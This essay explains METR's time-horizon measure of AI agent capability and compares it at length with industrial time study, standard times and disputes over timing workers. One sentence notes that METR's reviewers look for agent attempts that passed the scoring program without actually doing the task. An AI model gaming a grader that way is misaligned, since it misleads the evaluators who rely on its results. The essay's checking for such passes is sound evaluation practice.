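# Pitfalls of Measuring AI Capability by Human Task Completion Time

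## How AI agents are rated by human task time

The time horizon measures how capable an AI agent is, in units of human working time. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. For example, it might read a file, write a program, run it, look at the error message and try again. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risks of autonomous AI, introduced the measure in March 2025. Roughly speaking, an agent with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR plots the models' time horizons against their release dates, and researchers, businesspeople and journalists now cite the chart frequently, often as evidence of how soon AI could take over large amounts of office work.

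### Why benchmark scores are hard to interpret

Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored by percentage. The scores can rank two models that took the same test, but they have no unit outside it. A rise from 60% to 70% may reflect a small improvement or a very large one, depending on how hard the remaining problems are, and an employer can't tell from either figure what work the model could do.

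Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described further difficulties in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon. Many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved. Test builders also tend to select problems that current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. The most serious difficulty is that models reach the top of each new benchmark sooner than they did the last, and its scores then stop distinguishing between them. A test hard enough to challenge o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, a score near zero, while one easy enough for GPT-2 would give o1 nearly full marks, so neither test could show how far apart the two models are.

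Human time offers a way around this, because a three-second decision and an eight-hour programming project both have a place on the same scale.

### METR's procedure

One of METR's test tasks, munge_data, provides example files that show data before and after conversion from one format to another. The task is to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. Its human time, the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs to complete it, is 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues regarded projects of about this size as the shortest that could reasonably count as valuable work in their own right.

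The task belongs to a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that METR uses to test both agents and people. The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a set of software problems that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours, came from RE-Bench. METR wrote the other 66 tasks to also measure the weak models of earlier years. These are very short, such as picking out the shell script from four file names (three seconds). Every task in the suite has written instructions and an automatic scoring program.

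To time the tasks, METR first pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt them in the same computing environment that the agents will use. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. One slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. For example, if one baseliner had finished munge_data in 28 minutes and another in 112, the geometric mean would be 56 minutes and the ordinary mean 70. METR's researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable measurement. The first study drew on more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

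Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools and returns the results of its actions, and runs it on every task several times. In the first study, METR made about eight attempts per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its results, gives the current number as six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, so an agent whose conversion script worked in four out of eight attempts would have a 50% success rate on munge_data. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed the scoring program without doing the task.

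The longer a task takes people, the less often agents complete it. Across the 13 models in the first study, human time (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in average success. Models from before 2023 failed every task that took a person more than a minute, while the best models of early 2025 completed some tasks of more than four hours. This pattern lets METR fit a smooth curve to each agent's results, which falls from a high success rate on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

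For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the first study, the crossing point was 59 minutes. The munge_data task is slightly shorter than that, so the model's predicted chance of success on a task of that length was slightly above 50%. METR can also use the curve to find time horizons for other success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon was only about 15 minutes.

An agent's time horizon at a given success rate is the human completion time at which the fitted curve predicts that rate. When people quote a time horizon without naming a rate, they nearly always mean 50%.

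### The readings so far

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Twenty months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had already enlarged its suite once between those dates, to 228 tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026). In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent readings by up to about a fifth (METR, 2026). The table gives a selection of readings as METR published them, all but the last of which are historical.

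| Published | Agent's model | 50% time horizon | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | Original suite | Kwa and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | Original suite | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original suite | METR |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Enlarged suite | METR |
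| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks | Kinniment and colleagues |

These figures come from more than one task suite. When METR re-estimated GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, its time horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimates also became less certain as fewer tasks remained that agents could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. The tasks used for the November estimate include much longer ones and some open-ended work that is harder to score.

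The second headline figure is the doubling time, which is how long the best agents' time horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues put it at 212 days, or about seven months, for the period from 2019 to early 2025. Progress in 2024 looked faster, but they did not have enough data to be sure. On the enlarged suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months.

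Time horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. If the older trend had continued from 59 minutes in March 2025, the best agents would have had a time horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the reported figure.

A doubling time also means little without the years it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gave the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. That is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023, but the original paper's figure for the whole period was seven months.

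Some independent evidence supports the acceleration. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's data came mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and it cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers. METR's suite also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so the agreement supports an acceleration in software but is little evidence of one elsewhere.

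### Common misreadings

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though many mistake it for the length of time an agent can work on its own. The 56 minutes for munge_data came from people, and the calculation ignores how long an agent spends on the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent could run all night without accomplishing anything and still have a short time horizon.

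An agent with a two-hour time horizon cannot be relied on for every task that takes a person less than two hours. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard. In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are costly or hard to detect. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be very different. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its time horizon as first measured. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a two-hour task to delegate cannot tell from its length which group it belongs to.

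A task's measured time also depends on whom METR times. A baseliner who attempts munge_data has never seen the data, so an employee who handles those files every week might need far less than 56 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and it does not equate an eight-hour time horizon with a day of an experienced professional's work.

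Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. The measurements above cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method elsewhere, it found similar time horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The January 2026 note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Other models have since overtaken the ones measured, but the figures show how much time horizons differ between domains.

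A long task must also be a single piece of work. Converting a thousand unrelated data sets, at 56 minutes each, would take one person about 930 hours. METR would count this as a 56-minute task done a thousand times, since a thousand people (or copies of an agent) could divide the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

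The doubling time measures growth in the human time of the tasks that AI agents can manage, but news reports have often turned it into a statement about quality. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. There is no agreed sense in which an agent that manages two-hour tasks is twice as good as one that manages one-hour tasks. Equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of work that companies can automate. According to the January note, an agent that needs help half as often may need it with more complicated problems, and each may take a person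 longer to fix.

### What the measure's authors still claim

METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the same note's author said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On this view, it makes little sense to care whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The remaining claim is about the rate of improvement. METR's measurements range from about a second, for GPT-2, to many hours, so even large errors in single measurements have a limited effect on the trend. The note gives the example of GPT-2, whose time horizon might be half a second or three seconds. Six years later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, about 7,000 times the shorter value and about 1,200 times the longer one. By a rough calculation, that is one doubling every 5.6 months or every 7.1 months. The sixfold uncertainty about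 the starting point therefore changes the doubling time by about a quarter, and the models in between narrow the estimate further. The note also reaffirms the original forecast that time horizons would reach a month of working time, or 167 hours, in about 2030 if the long-run trend continued.

ErnestScribbler (2026) found a similar result in an outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

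The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend because it depends on the longest tasks, few of which have measured human times. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were all too high or all too low, the six-year trend would hardly change, but the apparent speed of progress since 2024 might change a lot.

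### From a timed task to a forecast of automation

Public discussion of the chart seldom stops at the rate of improvement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* described how people circulate it on social media with the suggestion, sometimes explicit, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Hardly anyone sets out the argument that leads from the one to the other. It seems to need something like the following premises:

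1. Skilled people really do need about 56 minutes for munge_data, and the other human times in the suite are about as accurate.
2. A curve fitted to an agent's passes and failures yields a single number that describes its ability fairly.
3. The tasks in the suite resemble the work that employers pay for.
4. Agents can also cope with what the tasks leave out, such as coordinating with colleagues, interruptions and waiting.
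5. Unusual cases and rare failures do not cost more than the successes are worth.
6. When an agent completes a 56-minute task, somebody saves close to 56 minutes.
7. The time horizon will keep doubling at something like its present rate.
8. Therefore, agents will be able to take over most knowledge work within a few years.

METR's evidence bears mainly on the first two premises and on the part of the seventh that concerns the past. Kwa and colleagues were careful about the third premise. They made their forecast conditional on the results carrying over to real software work, and they forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks, which is much less than automating jobs. METR says plainly on its own page that an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

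Critics have also recently focused on the third premise. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of models. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam took the projections from estimates that convert scores on a different index of AI capability into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. Some of the gap may therefore come from the conversion rather than from differences between test tasks and real work.

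## How industry turned stopwatch readings into standard times

Time study means timing people at work to decide how long a job should take. Factories took it up in the 1880s, and engineers, managers and unions have argued about it ever since. METR's timing procedure ends with an average of the successful attempts, which is roughly where the calculations in a time study begin. An industrial engineer would call that average the observed time and correct it twice, first for how fast the workers were going and then for the breaks and delays of an ordinary day. The corrected figure is the standard time, which is how long the job is officially supposed to take. Employers use standard times to set pay, plan production and work out how many people they need.

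### From a stopwatch reading to a standard

Pigage and Tucker (1954), in *Motion and Time Study*, explained the procedure to managers and unions with the example of a worker who drills holes in pins. Timing comes fairly late in the procedure. The analyst first settles the method by watching the job, asking why the worker does each step and removing the steps that have no good reason. The analyst then describes the method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the layout of the bench, the speed of the drill and what each hand does.

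The method comes first because it affects the time so much. Workers on the same job often produce at different rates because they use different methods, even if they all move at the same speed. In another of Pigage and Tucker's examples, a worker who straightened welded brackets often had one hand idle, until an engineer built a simple block to hold the bracket in place. A time measured without the block would have been no use afterwards, because a standard time applies to only one method. The company has to set a new one when the method changes.

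Next, the analyst chooses a worker trained in the method and divides the job into elements, which are short stretches of work with a clear start and end. The drilling job had three elements: swapping the finished pin for a new one, clamping the pin and lowering the drill, and drilling the hole. Analysts time machine-controlled elements separately because a machine on automatic feed runs at the same speed regardless of the operator. They also avoid elements shorter than 0.04 minutes (2.4 seconds), which are too short to time with an ordinary stopwatch.

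The analyst then times the worker over many cycles. Ten readings of the first drilling element ranged from 0.05 to 0.08 minutes and averaged 0.063. Pigage and Tucker advised keeping every reading unless the worker had departed from the method, because an analyst free to drop any odd-looking reading could choose the result. Statistics could show how many readings were enough, but most plants let the analyst decide by feel.

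The average describes only the person on the drill, who might be unusually quick or slow. The analyst therefore judges the worker's speed against a normal pace of 100%, and this judgement is called a rating. The analyst rated the driller at 110% on the first element and multiplied the average by 1.10, on the grounds that someone at a normal pace would have needed longer. The result is the normal time.

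Normal pace is a convention, and it is usually slower than the average worker's pace. King Saud University's *Introduction to Work Measurement* (2017), a set of lecture slides, gives walking at three miles an hour on flat ground as a benchmark for normal pace. It also says that companies typically set the standard so that an average worker can work at 130% of it. Under that convention, a job that takes the average worker 10 minutes has a normal time of 13 minutes.

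Finally, the analyst adds an allowance for personal needs, fatigue and unavoidable delay. With allowances, the three drilling elements came to 0.08, 0.05 and 0.26 minutes. The standard time was therefore 0.39 minutes a pin, or about 154 pins an hour.

### The formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

standard time = observed time × rating × (1 + allowance)

Suppose a job has an observed time of 12.0 minutes, and the analyst rates the worker at 110%. The normal time is 12.0 × 1.10 = 13.2 minutes. With an allowance of 15%, the standard time is 13.2 × 1.15 = 15.2 minutes. The rating and the allowance together add more than three minutes to the stopwatch reading. If the analyst had rated the same worker at 100%, the standard time would have been 13.8 minutes.

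There is a further choice hidden in the 15%. The formula above treats it as a share of working time, so each 13.2 minutes of work earns about two minutes of allowance. A company could instead mean 15% of the whole shift. In an eight-hour day of 480 minutes, that sets aside 72 minutes and leaves 408 for work, which is enough for 30.9 jobs. Dividing the full 480 minutes by 30.9 gives 15.5 minutes a job. The shorter calculation is:

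standard time = normal time / (1 − allowance) = 13.2 / 0.85 = 15.5 minutes

The standard is now about 2% longer, although nothing about the job or the worker has changed. *Time Standards* (2016), a handbook text, gives both formulas and treats the choice between them as a matter of company policy.

The gap between the two conventions grows roughly with the square of the allowance, so it can be much larger than 2%. *The Eight-Hour Workday* (Kaitz and Miller, 1991) gives the example of an electrician mounting a 40-pound piece of equipment in a ship's machinery space. The normal time was 45 minutes, and the allowances for things like noise, poor light, a filter mask and shift meetings came to 37.45% of the shift. That made the standard time 72 minutes, whereas applying the same percentage to working time would have made it 62. Anyone who compares two standard times, or compares one with a raw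 measurement such as METR's 56 minutes for munge_data, needs to know which conventions went into them.

### Taylor at Midvale and Bethlehem

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer most closely associated with time study, began timing jobs at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in about 1883. Drury (1915), in *Scientific Management*, traced the idea to a quarrel over pay. Midvale paid its machinists by the piece, and they feared the company would cut the rate if it learned how much they could produce. Taylor thought they were doing about a third of a good day's work. As a gang boss, he had tried to make them work faster, and the struggle had made him miserable.

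Taylor thought the problem was that nobody knew what a full day's work was. If managers could find out by measurement, he believed, there would be nothing left to fight about. The Wilson Quarterly's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship* describes this as an attempt to use neutral science to settle what he and the men could not. In *Shop Management*, the 1903 paper that set out his system, Taylor said his main aim was to study accurately how long work takes.

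From 1898 he applied the system at Bethlehem Steel. According to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, he found that men shovelled the most in a day when each load weighed 21.5 pounds, and he had the company buy a different shovel for each material so that every load weighed about that much. After three years, 140 men did the work that 500 had done before. The cost of handling materials fell by half, even with a 60% pay rise for the shovellers and new wages for instructors and planners. These gains were not all due to the stopwatch, since the men also had better tools and a plan for the day's work.

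Taylor's most famous story concerned a labourer he called "Schmidt", who loaded 47 tons of pig iron a day onto railway cars where the usual amount had been 12.5. His pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. The novelist Upton Sinclair objected that the man was doing nearly four times the work for 61% more money. Historians have since doubted Taylor's account, which American Heritage calls "fanciful". In 1974, Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared it with surviving records in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* and found that Taylor's assistants had picked strong men, timed them loading at full speed for a short while and scaled the result up to a whole day. The assistants then took off about 40% for rest and delays without any study to support that figure, so the daily target depended as much on a guess as on the timing.

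Practice in most factories also differed from the system Taylor described. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, examined actual installations and found that they resembled the published version only superficially. Many employers adopted the time studies without the better tools or the planning, and *A Mental Revolution*, a collection of essays on Taylor's legacy, connects this piecemeal use with the hostility of organised labour.

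### Motion study and tabulated times

Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor, and Lillian Gilbreth, a psychologist, were more interested in how people worked than in how long they took. They filmed workers with a timing device and studied the film motion by motion. They concluded that every manual job consisted of combinations of 17 basic motions, such as reaching and grasping, which they called "therbligs" (roughly Gilbreth backwards). They published *Applied Motion Study* in 1917.

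In the early 1920s the Gilbreths argued that stopwatch readings were too inaccurate to count as science and that a column of times did not record the method that produced them. A film recorded both the method and the time, and other people could check it later. The second criticism was the stronger one, and ordinary time study gradually changed to address it. By 1954 Pigage and Tucker were telling analysts to do a motion study before they timed anything. Filming remained uncommon because it was expensive.

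Predetermined time systems removed the need to time each job with a stopwatch. The best known is methods-time measurement (MTM), which Harold Maynard and two colleagues published as a book in 1948. An analyst lists the motions a job requires, looks up a time for each in a table and adds up the times. MTM's unit is a hundred-thousandth of an hour, or 0.036 seconds. For a ten-inch reach to a single object, an easy grasp, a ten-inch move and a release, the tables give 11.5 + 2.0 + 12.2 + 2.0 = 27.7 units, which is almost exactly one second.

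A company can use this method to set a standard for a job that nobody has done yet, without having an analyst judge a particular worker's pace. But Kaitz and Miller pointed out that the times already have a pace rating built into them, because somebody rated the workers whose motions went into the tables. The analyst still has to add allowances.

MTM also requires a job that can be broken into motions whose times add up. Putting pins in a jig meets this requirement, but munge_data would not, because most of its 56 minutes probably goes on working out the conversion rules, and no table lists a time for noticing a pattern. Kaitz and Miller met a milder form of this problem in ship repair, where jobs are long and seldom repeated, and a worker may finish one before reaching full speed. They thought there was no precise way to measure such complexity and suggested a single correction factor for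 the whole shipyard. Ship repair resembles METR's tasks much more closely than drill press work does, and industrial time standards were roughest there.

### Watertown, Congress and the Hoxie inquiry

Few people outside engineering had heard of Taylor's methods before November 1910. That month the lawyer Louis Brandeis, who was opposing a rise in railway freight rates, called efficiency experts before the Interstate Commerce Commission. They testified that the methods, which Brandeis and his allies had agreed to call scientific management, had at least doubled output per worker in jobs such as shovelling coal and laying bricks. One of them, Harrington Emerson, said that greater efficiency could save the railways a million dollars a day. The newspapers loved the figure, but Drury noted that the commission gave the whole subject only two short paragraphs. It ruled against the rate rise mainly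 for other reasons and remarked that nobody had shown these methods could work across much of railway operation. Emerson went from results on well-defined tasks to savings across a whole industry, as people now do when they make forecasts from METR's chart.

The following summer, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, walked out for a few days because they refused to work under the stopwatch. They objected partly to the indignity of being timed. Union leaders also argued that the resulting number could not be a scientific finding, because it included the analyst's decision about how hard a man ought to work. An employer who wanted more output could get it by pressuring the analyst.

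A committee of the House of Representatives investigated, and Taylor testified before it in 1912. John Frey, a trade unionist, wrote in 1916 that the committee's report had upheld labour's complaints about excessive speed and harsh discipline, while Drury read it as cautiously approving some features of the system and condemning others. Congress later prohibited stopwatch timing and bonus payments in government works, but private employers could continue to use both.

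The federal Commission on Industrial Relations then asked Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, to investigate the system more widely. He worked with Frey and with Robert Valentine, a management consultant, so that both sides were represented on the inquiry. Hoxie's book *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915), which gave his own views rather than the commission's, concluded that time study was far less objective than its promoters claimed. The results depended on individual judgement at many points, including the choice of worker, the treatment of the readings and the size of the allowance, so two competent analysts could set different standards for the same job.

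Hoxie's objection holds even if a particular standard was fair or generous. Taylor had promised a figure that would end bargaining, so Hoxie only had to show that the procedure left analysts free to reach different answers, not that they were biased against workers.

### The defenders' case

Taylor's defenders think his critics have misjudged his intentions. Emiliani (2022) argues that men at the time worked slowly because the work was too hard, and that an important aim of scientific management was to make it easier. The shovels at Bethlehem partly support this view. However, Taylor gave a different reason in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), where he wrote that in nineteen out of twenty industrial establishments the workmen believed it was against their interests to do their best. Easier work would not have solved that problem of trust.

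The economic defence is stronger, because higher output could pay for both higher wages and lower prices. Reformers such as Brandeis supported the system for this reason. Taylor insisted on bonuses of 30% to 60% or more for workers who met the new standards.

Time study also has a practical defence that doesn't depend on its being a science. An employer who pays by output has to set a rate somehow, and the older methods were cruder. Midvale had once paid the same price for turning any steel tyre, however much metal the machinist had to remove. A time study at least leaves a record of the method, the readings, the rating and the allowance, and a worker who thinks the standard is unfair can dispute any of them. Pigage and Tucker wanted companies to guarantee not to change a standard unless the method, materials or conditions changed, which would have addressed the Midvale machinists' fear of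 a rate cut. They also wanted management and labour to use films of typical jobs to agree on a normal pace.

Forty years after Hoxie's inquiry, Pigage and Tucker conceded his main point in the same bulletin. They wrote that no method of rating had yet removed human judgement satisfactorily, and they described parts of time study as an art. American Heritage reports that within a few years of Taylor's death in 1915, most unions had stopped opposing his ideas and were asking for a say in what counted as a fair day's work. Both sides had in effect accepted that a standard time was partly measured and partly agreed.

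Industry still uses time study. The Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers' terminology standard, *Z94.17*, still defines standard time as normal time plus allowances. It says use of the techniques has plateaued because companies that mechanise focus less on the productivity of each workplace, but that planners and incentive schemes will continue to need them.

### Which criticisms carry over to time horizons

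Standard times and time horizons are both based on timing people, but a manager uses a standard time to decide what to expect of a worker who follows a fixed method, while METR uses human time to measure how difficult a task is. For example, METR's time for munge_data is 56 minutes, but nobody has to finish the task that quickly to avoid losing pay.

This changes how much an error matters. If a company makes the 15.2-minute standard a fifth too short, a worker on piece rates has to do 25% more jobs for the same money. If METR made all its human times a fifth too short, the doubling time would be exactly the same. To see why, let H be an agent's true time horizon and k the factor by which all the human times are wrong. The measured time horizon is kH, and

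log₂(kH) = log₂ k + log₂ H

The error adds the same amount to every point on METR's logarithmic chart, so the line moves up or down without changing its slope. This holds only if k is the same for short and long tasks. An error that grew with task length would bend the line.

Much of the unions' case against time study therefore doesn't apply directly to measuring AI. An agent doesn't get exhausted when the standard is too tight, and METR isn't trying to break a craft into simple steps so that cheaper workers can do it. METR's baseliners also earn more for being fast, whereas the machinists at Midvale had good reason to look slow.

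Hoxie's objection also applies to METR, although METR exercises its judgement in different places. It does not rate anyone's pace, but it decides whom to hire as baseliners and estimates a time when it has no usable measurement. The choice of baseliners partly acts as a rating, because a faster group would make every task look shorter. A time study records its rating as a number that others can challenge, whereas the effect of hiring one group rather than another is much harder to see.

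The Gilbreths' complaint about method also partly applies here. METR fixes the instructions and the computing environment but lets baseliners find their own way through the task. On munge_data, one might write the whole conversion from scratch while another remembers a library that does half of it. An industrial engineer would treat these as two jobs with two standard times. Averaging the times is reasonable for a scale of difficulty, since the aim is to find out how long skilled people take when left to themselves. But the result depends on the tools people have. If a better library became common, munge_data would take people less time even though the task had not changed, and an agent with the same abilities would have a shorter time horizon on a freshly timed suite.

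The other industrial objections apply when somebody uses human time to plan staffing. Suppose a company reads that an agent has an eight-hour time horizon and concludes that it can do without one full-time employee. The company is treating human time as a standard time, although nobody has fixed the method, rated the baseliners against the company's staff or added an allowance for the rest of the working day, all of which Pigage and Tucker would have required before a factory used a time to set its drill operators' pay.

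## Whose time is measured, and how well

A stopwatch records how long one person took on one day. A reading of 12 minutes could come from an ordinary worker on a 12-minute job, a tired one on a 10-minute job, or the fastest worker in the shop on a job that takes most people 14. Factories dealt with this by having an analyst rate the worker's pace. METR instead hires several skilled people for each task and averages their times. Neither method is exact, and for time horizons it matters a great deal whether the errors are about the same size on short and long tasks.

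### How factories judged a worker's pace

Levelling, one of the best-known rating methods, came from Westinghouse Electric, and Lowry, Maynard and Stegemerten published it in 1927. The analyst grades the worker's skill and effort, the working conditions and the consistency of the readings. Each grade has a number, and the analyst adds the four numbers to 1 to get the rating.

| Factor | Best grade | Average | Worst grade |
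|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | +0.15 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Effort | +0.13 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Conditions | +0.06 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Consistency | +0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

For the job with an observed time of 12.0 minutes, an analyst could arrive at the 110% rating by grading the worker's skill as excellent (+0.08), the effort as good (+0.02) and everything else as average. A colleague who graded the skill as only good (+0.03) would get 105%, and the normal time would drop from 13.2 minutes to 12.6. Levelling shows exactly where the two analysts disagree, but not which of them is right.

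Companies train and test their analysts with films of a job done at known speeds. Textbooks commonly treat a rating as good if it is within about five percentage points of the agreed figure. Two good analysts can therefore differ by ten points, which is 1.2 minutes on this job.

In such tests, analysts also tend to rate slow workers too high and fast workers too low, an error known as flat rating. Suppose a job has a normal time of 12 minutes. A worker at 120% of normal pace finishes in 10 minutes, and an analyst who rates that pace at only 110% sets a normal time of 11 minutes. A worker at 80% takes 15 minutes, and a rating of 90% gives a normal time of 13.5 minutes. The ratings have removed only half of the difference between the two workers' times.

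Rating is harder still when workers hide their real pace. The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop from late 1944 to the summer of 1945 and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The operators were on piecework with a guaranteed 85 cents an hour. On easy jobs they stopped at about $1.25 an hour, because they expected the company to cut the price of any job that paid more. On badly priced jobs they hardly tried and took the guaranteed pay. The shop's output records therefore reflected what the men had agreed to produce and were a poor measure of how fast they could work.

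They also slowed down when someone came to time them. An experienced operator advised Roy to add movements that he would leave out once the company had set the price. Another warned him to run a new job slowly even before the timing, since the time-study analysts would compare their readings with his earlier output. An analyst who suspected this could lower the rating, but then the standard depended on how well they had guessed the size of the deception.

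METR's baseliners have much less reason to do this, because a baseliner does a task once and never has to meet the time again.

### METR's baseliners and their pay

The 140 baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Each attempted about four tasks. Nathan Witkin objected in Transformer that METR had found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. He argued that a group this small and connected cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans", the word METR used in its publicity. That word is too broad, but it is less clear whether the selection made the measured times longer or shorter, because graduates of leading universities may well be faster than the average engineer.

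Witkin also criticized how METR paid its baseliners. They were paid $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker earned more per task. METR added a bonus for anyone who succeeded, equal to half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and a bonus for the fastest person, equal to the full hourly rate times that average.

Suppose the rate is $75 an hour and the average time is four hours. A baseliner who succeeds in three hours and is the fastest earns $225 in wages and $450 in bonuses, or $675. One who takes five hours earns $375 in wages and a $150 bonus, or $525. Anyone with a chance of coming first therefore has a financial reason to work fast. For everyone else, Witkin's point holds for a single task, because stretching it by an hour earns another $75. But a baseliner who finishes early can spend that hour on the next task for the same wage and a chance of another bonus,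 so the scheme rewards working slowly only if there is no other task to do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, describes a different side effect of the pay scheme. Baseliners could earn more by guessing quickly, or by giving up early on a task that was going badly and moving on to a more promising one. This may therefore have distorted the number of failures more than the times of successful attempts.

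METR did not use this procedure for every task. Its own employees did the very short tasks in a special web application, because the usual system adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much error for a task that takes two seconds. For the machine-learning research problems, METR fixed the time instead of measuring it. Baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. An agent that passes has matched what a typical baseliner achieves in about eight hours, which is slightly different from finishing a task that takes eight hours.

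### How accurate the human times are

METR typically has about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of the enlarged suite. For 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66), METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate of the time, up from 12% (21 of 170) in the original suite.

METR compared different people's successful attempts at the same task to find out how noisy the measurements are. It concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. It also checked a researcher's estimates for tasks that were later timed, and found that 80% of them were within a factor of four.

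Suppose the true length of munge_data is 56 minutes. A single baseliner might easily take 19 minutes or nearly three hours. Averaging several people helps a lot. If the errors are independent, the average of four successful attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length, or between 34 and 92 minutes, four times out of five. That range is still far wider than the ten points that can separate two competent industrial raters. However, the raters are watching one worker follow one method, while METR's times also vary with who does the task and how they choose to do it.

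### One task, four attempts and three human times

METR also has to decide how to combine the attempts. Suppose four baseliners try a task. Two succeed in 2 hours each, one succeeds in 6 hours 45 minutes, and the fourth gives up after 6 hours.

METR's method excludes the failure and takes the geometric mean of the successes, which is the cube root of 2 × 2 × 6.75, or 3 hours. The arithmetic mean is 3 hours 35 minutes. Across METR's tasks, using the arithmetic mean would have increased average times by about 25%. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times are roughly log-normally distributed (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale) and because it better predicts the agents' success.

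A survival analysis also uses the failure. The name comes from medicine, where a patient who leaves a study alive after six years is known to have survived at least that long. In the same way, the fourth baseliner needed more than six hours, though nobody knows how much more. The analysis looks for the typical time *m* that makes all four results most likely, by maximising

L(m) = f(2; m) × f(2; m) × f(6.75; m) × S(6; m)

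Here f is the probability density of finishing at a given time, and S(6; m) is the probability of not having finished after six hours. If times are log-normal, with the spread between baseliners that METR measured, the best estimate of *m* is about 4 hours.

| Method | Failure counted? | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (METR's method) | No | 3 hours |
| Arithmetic mean | No | 3 hours 35 minutes |
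| Survival analysis | Yes | about 4 hours |

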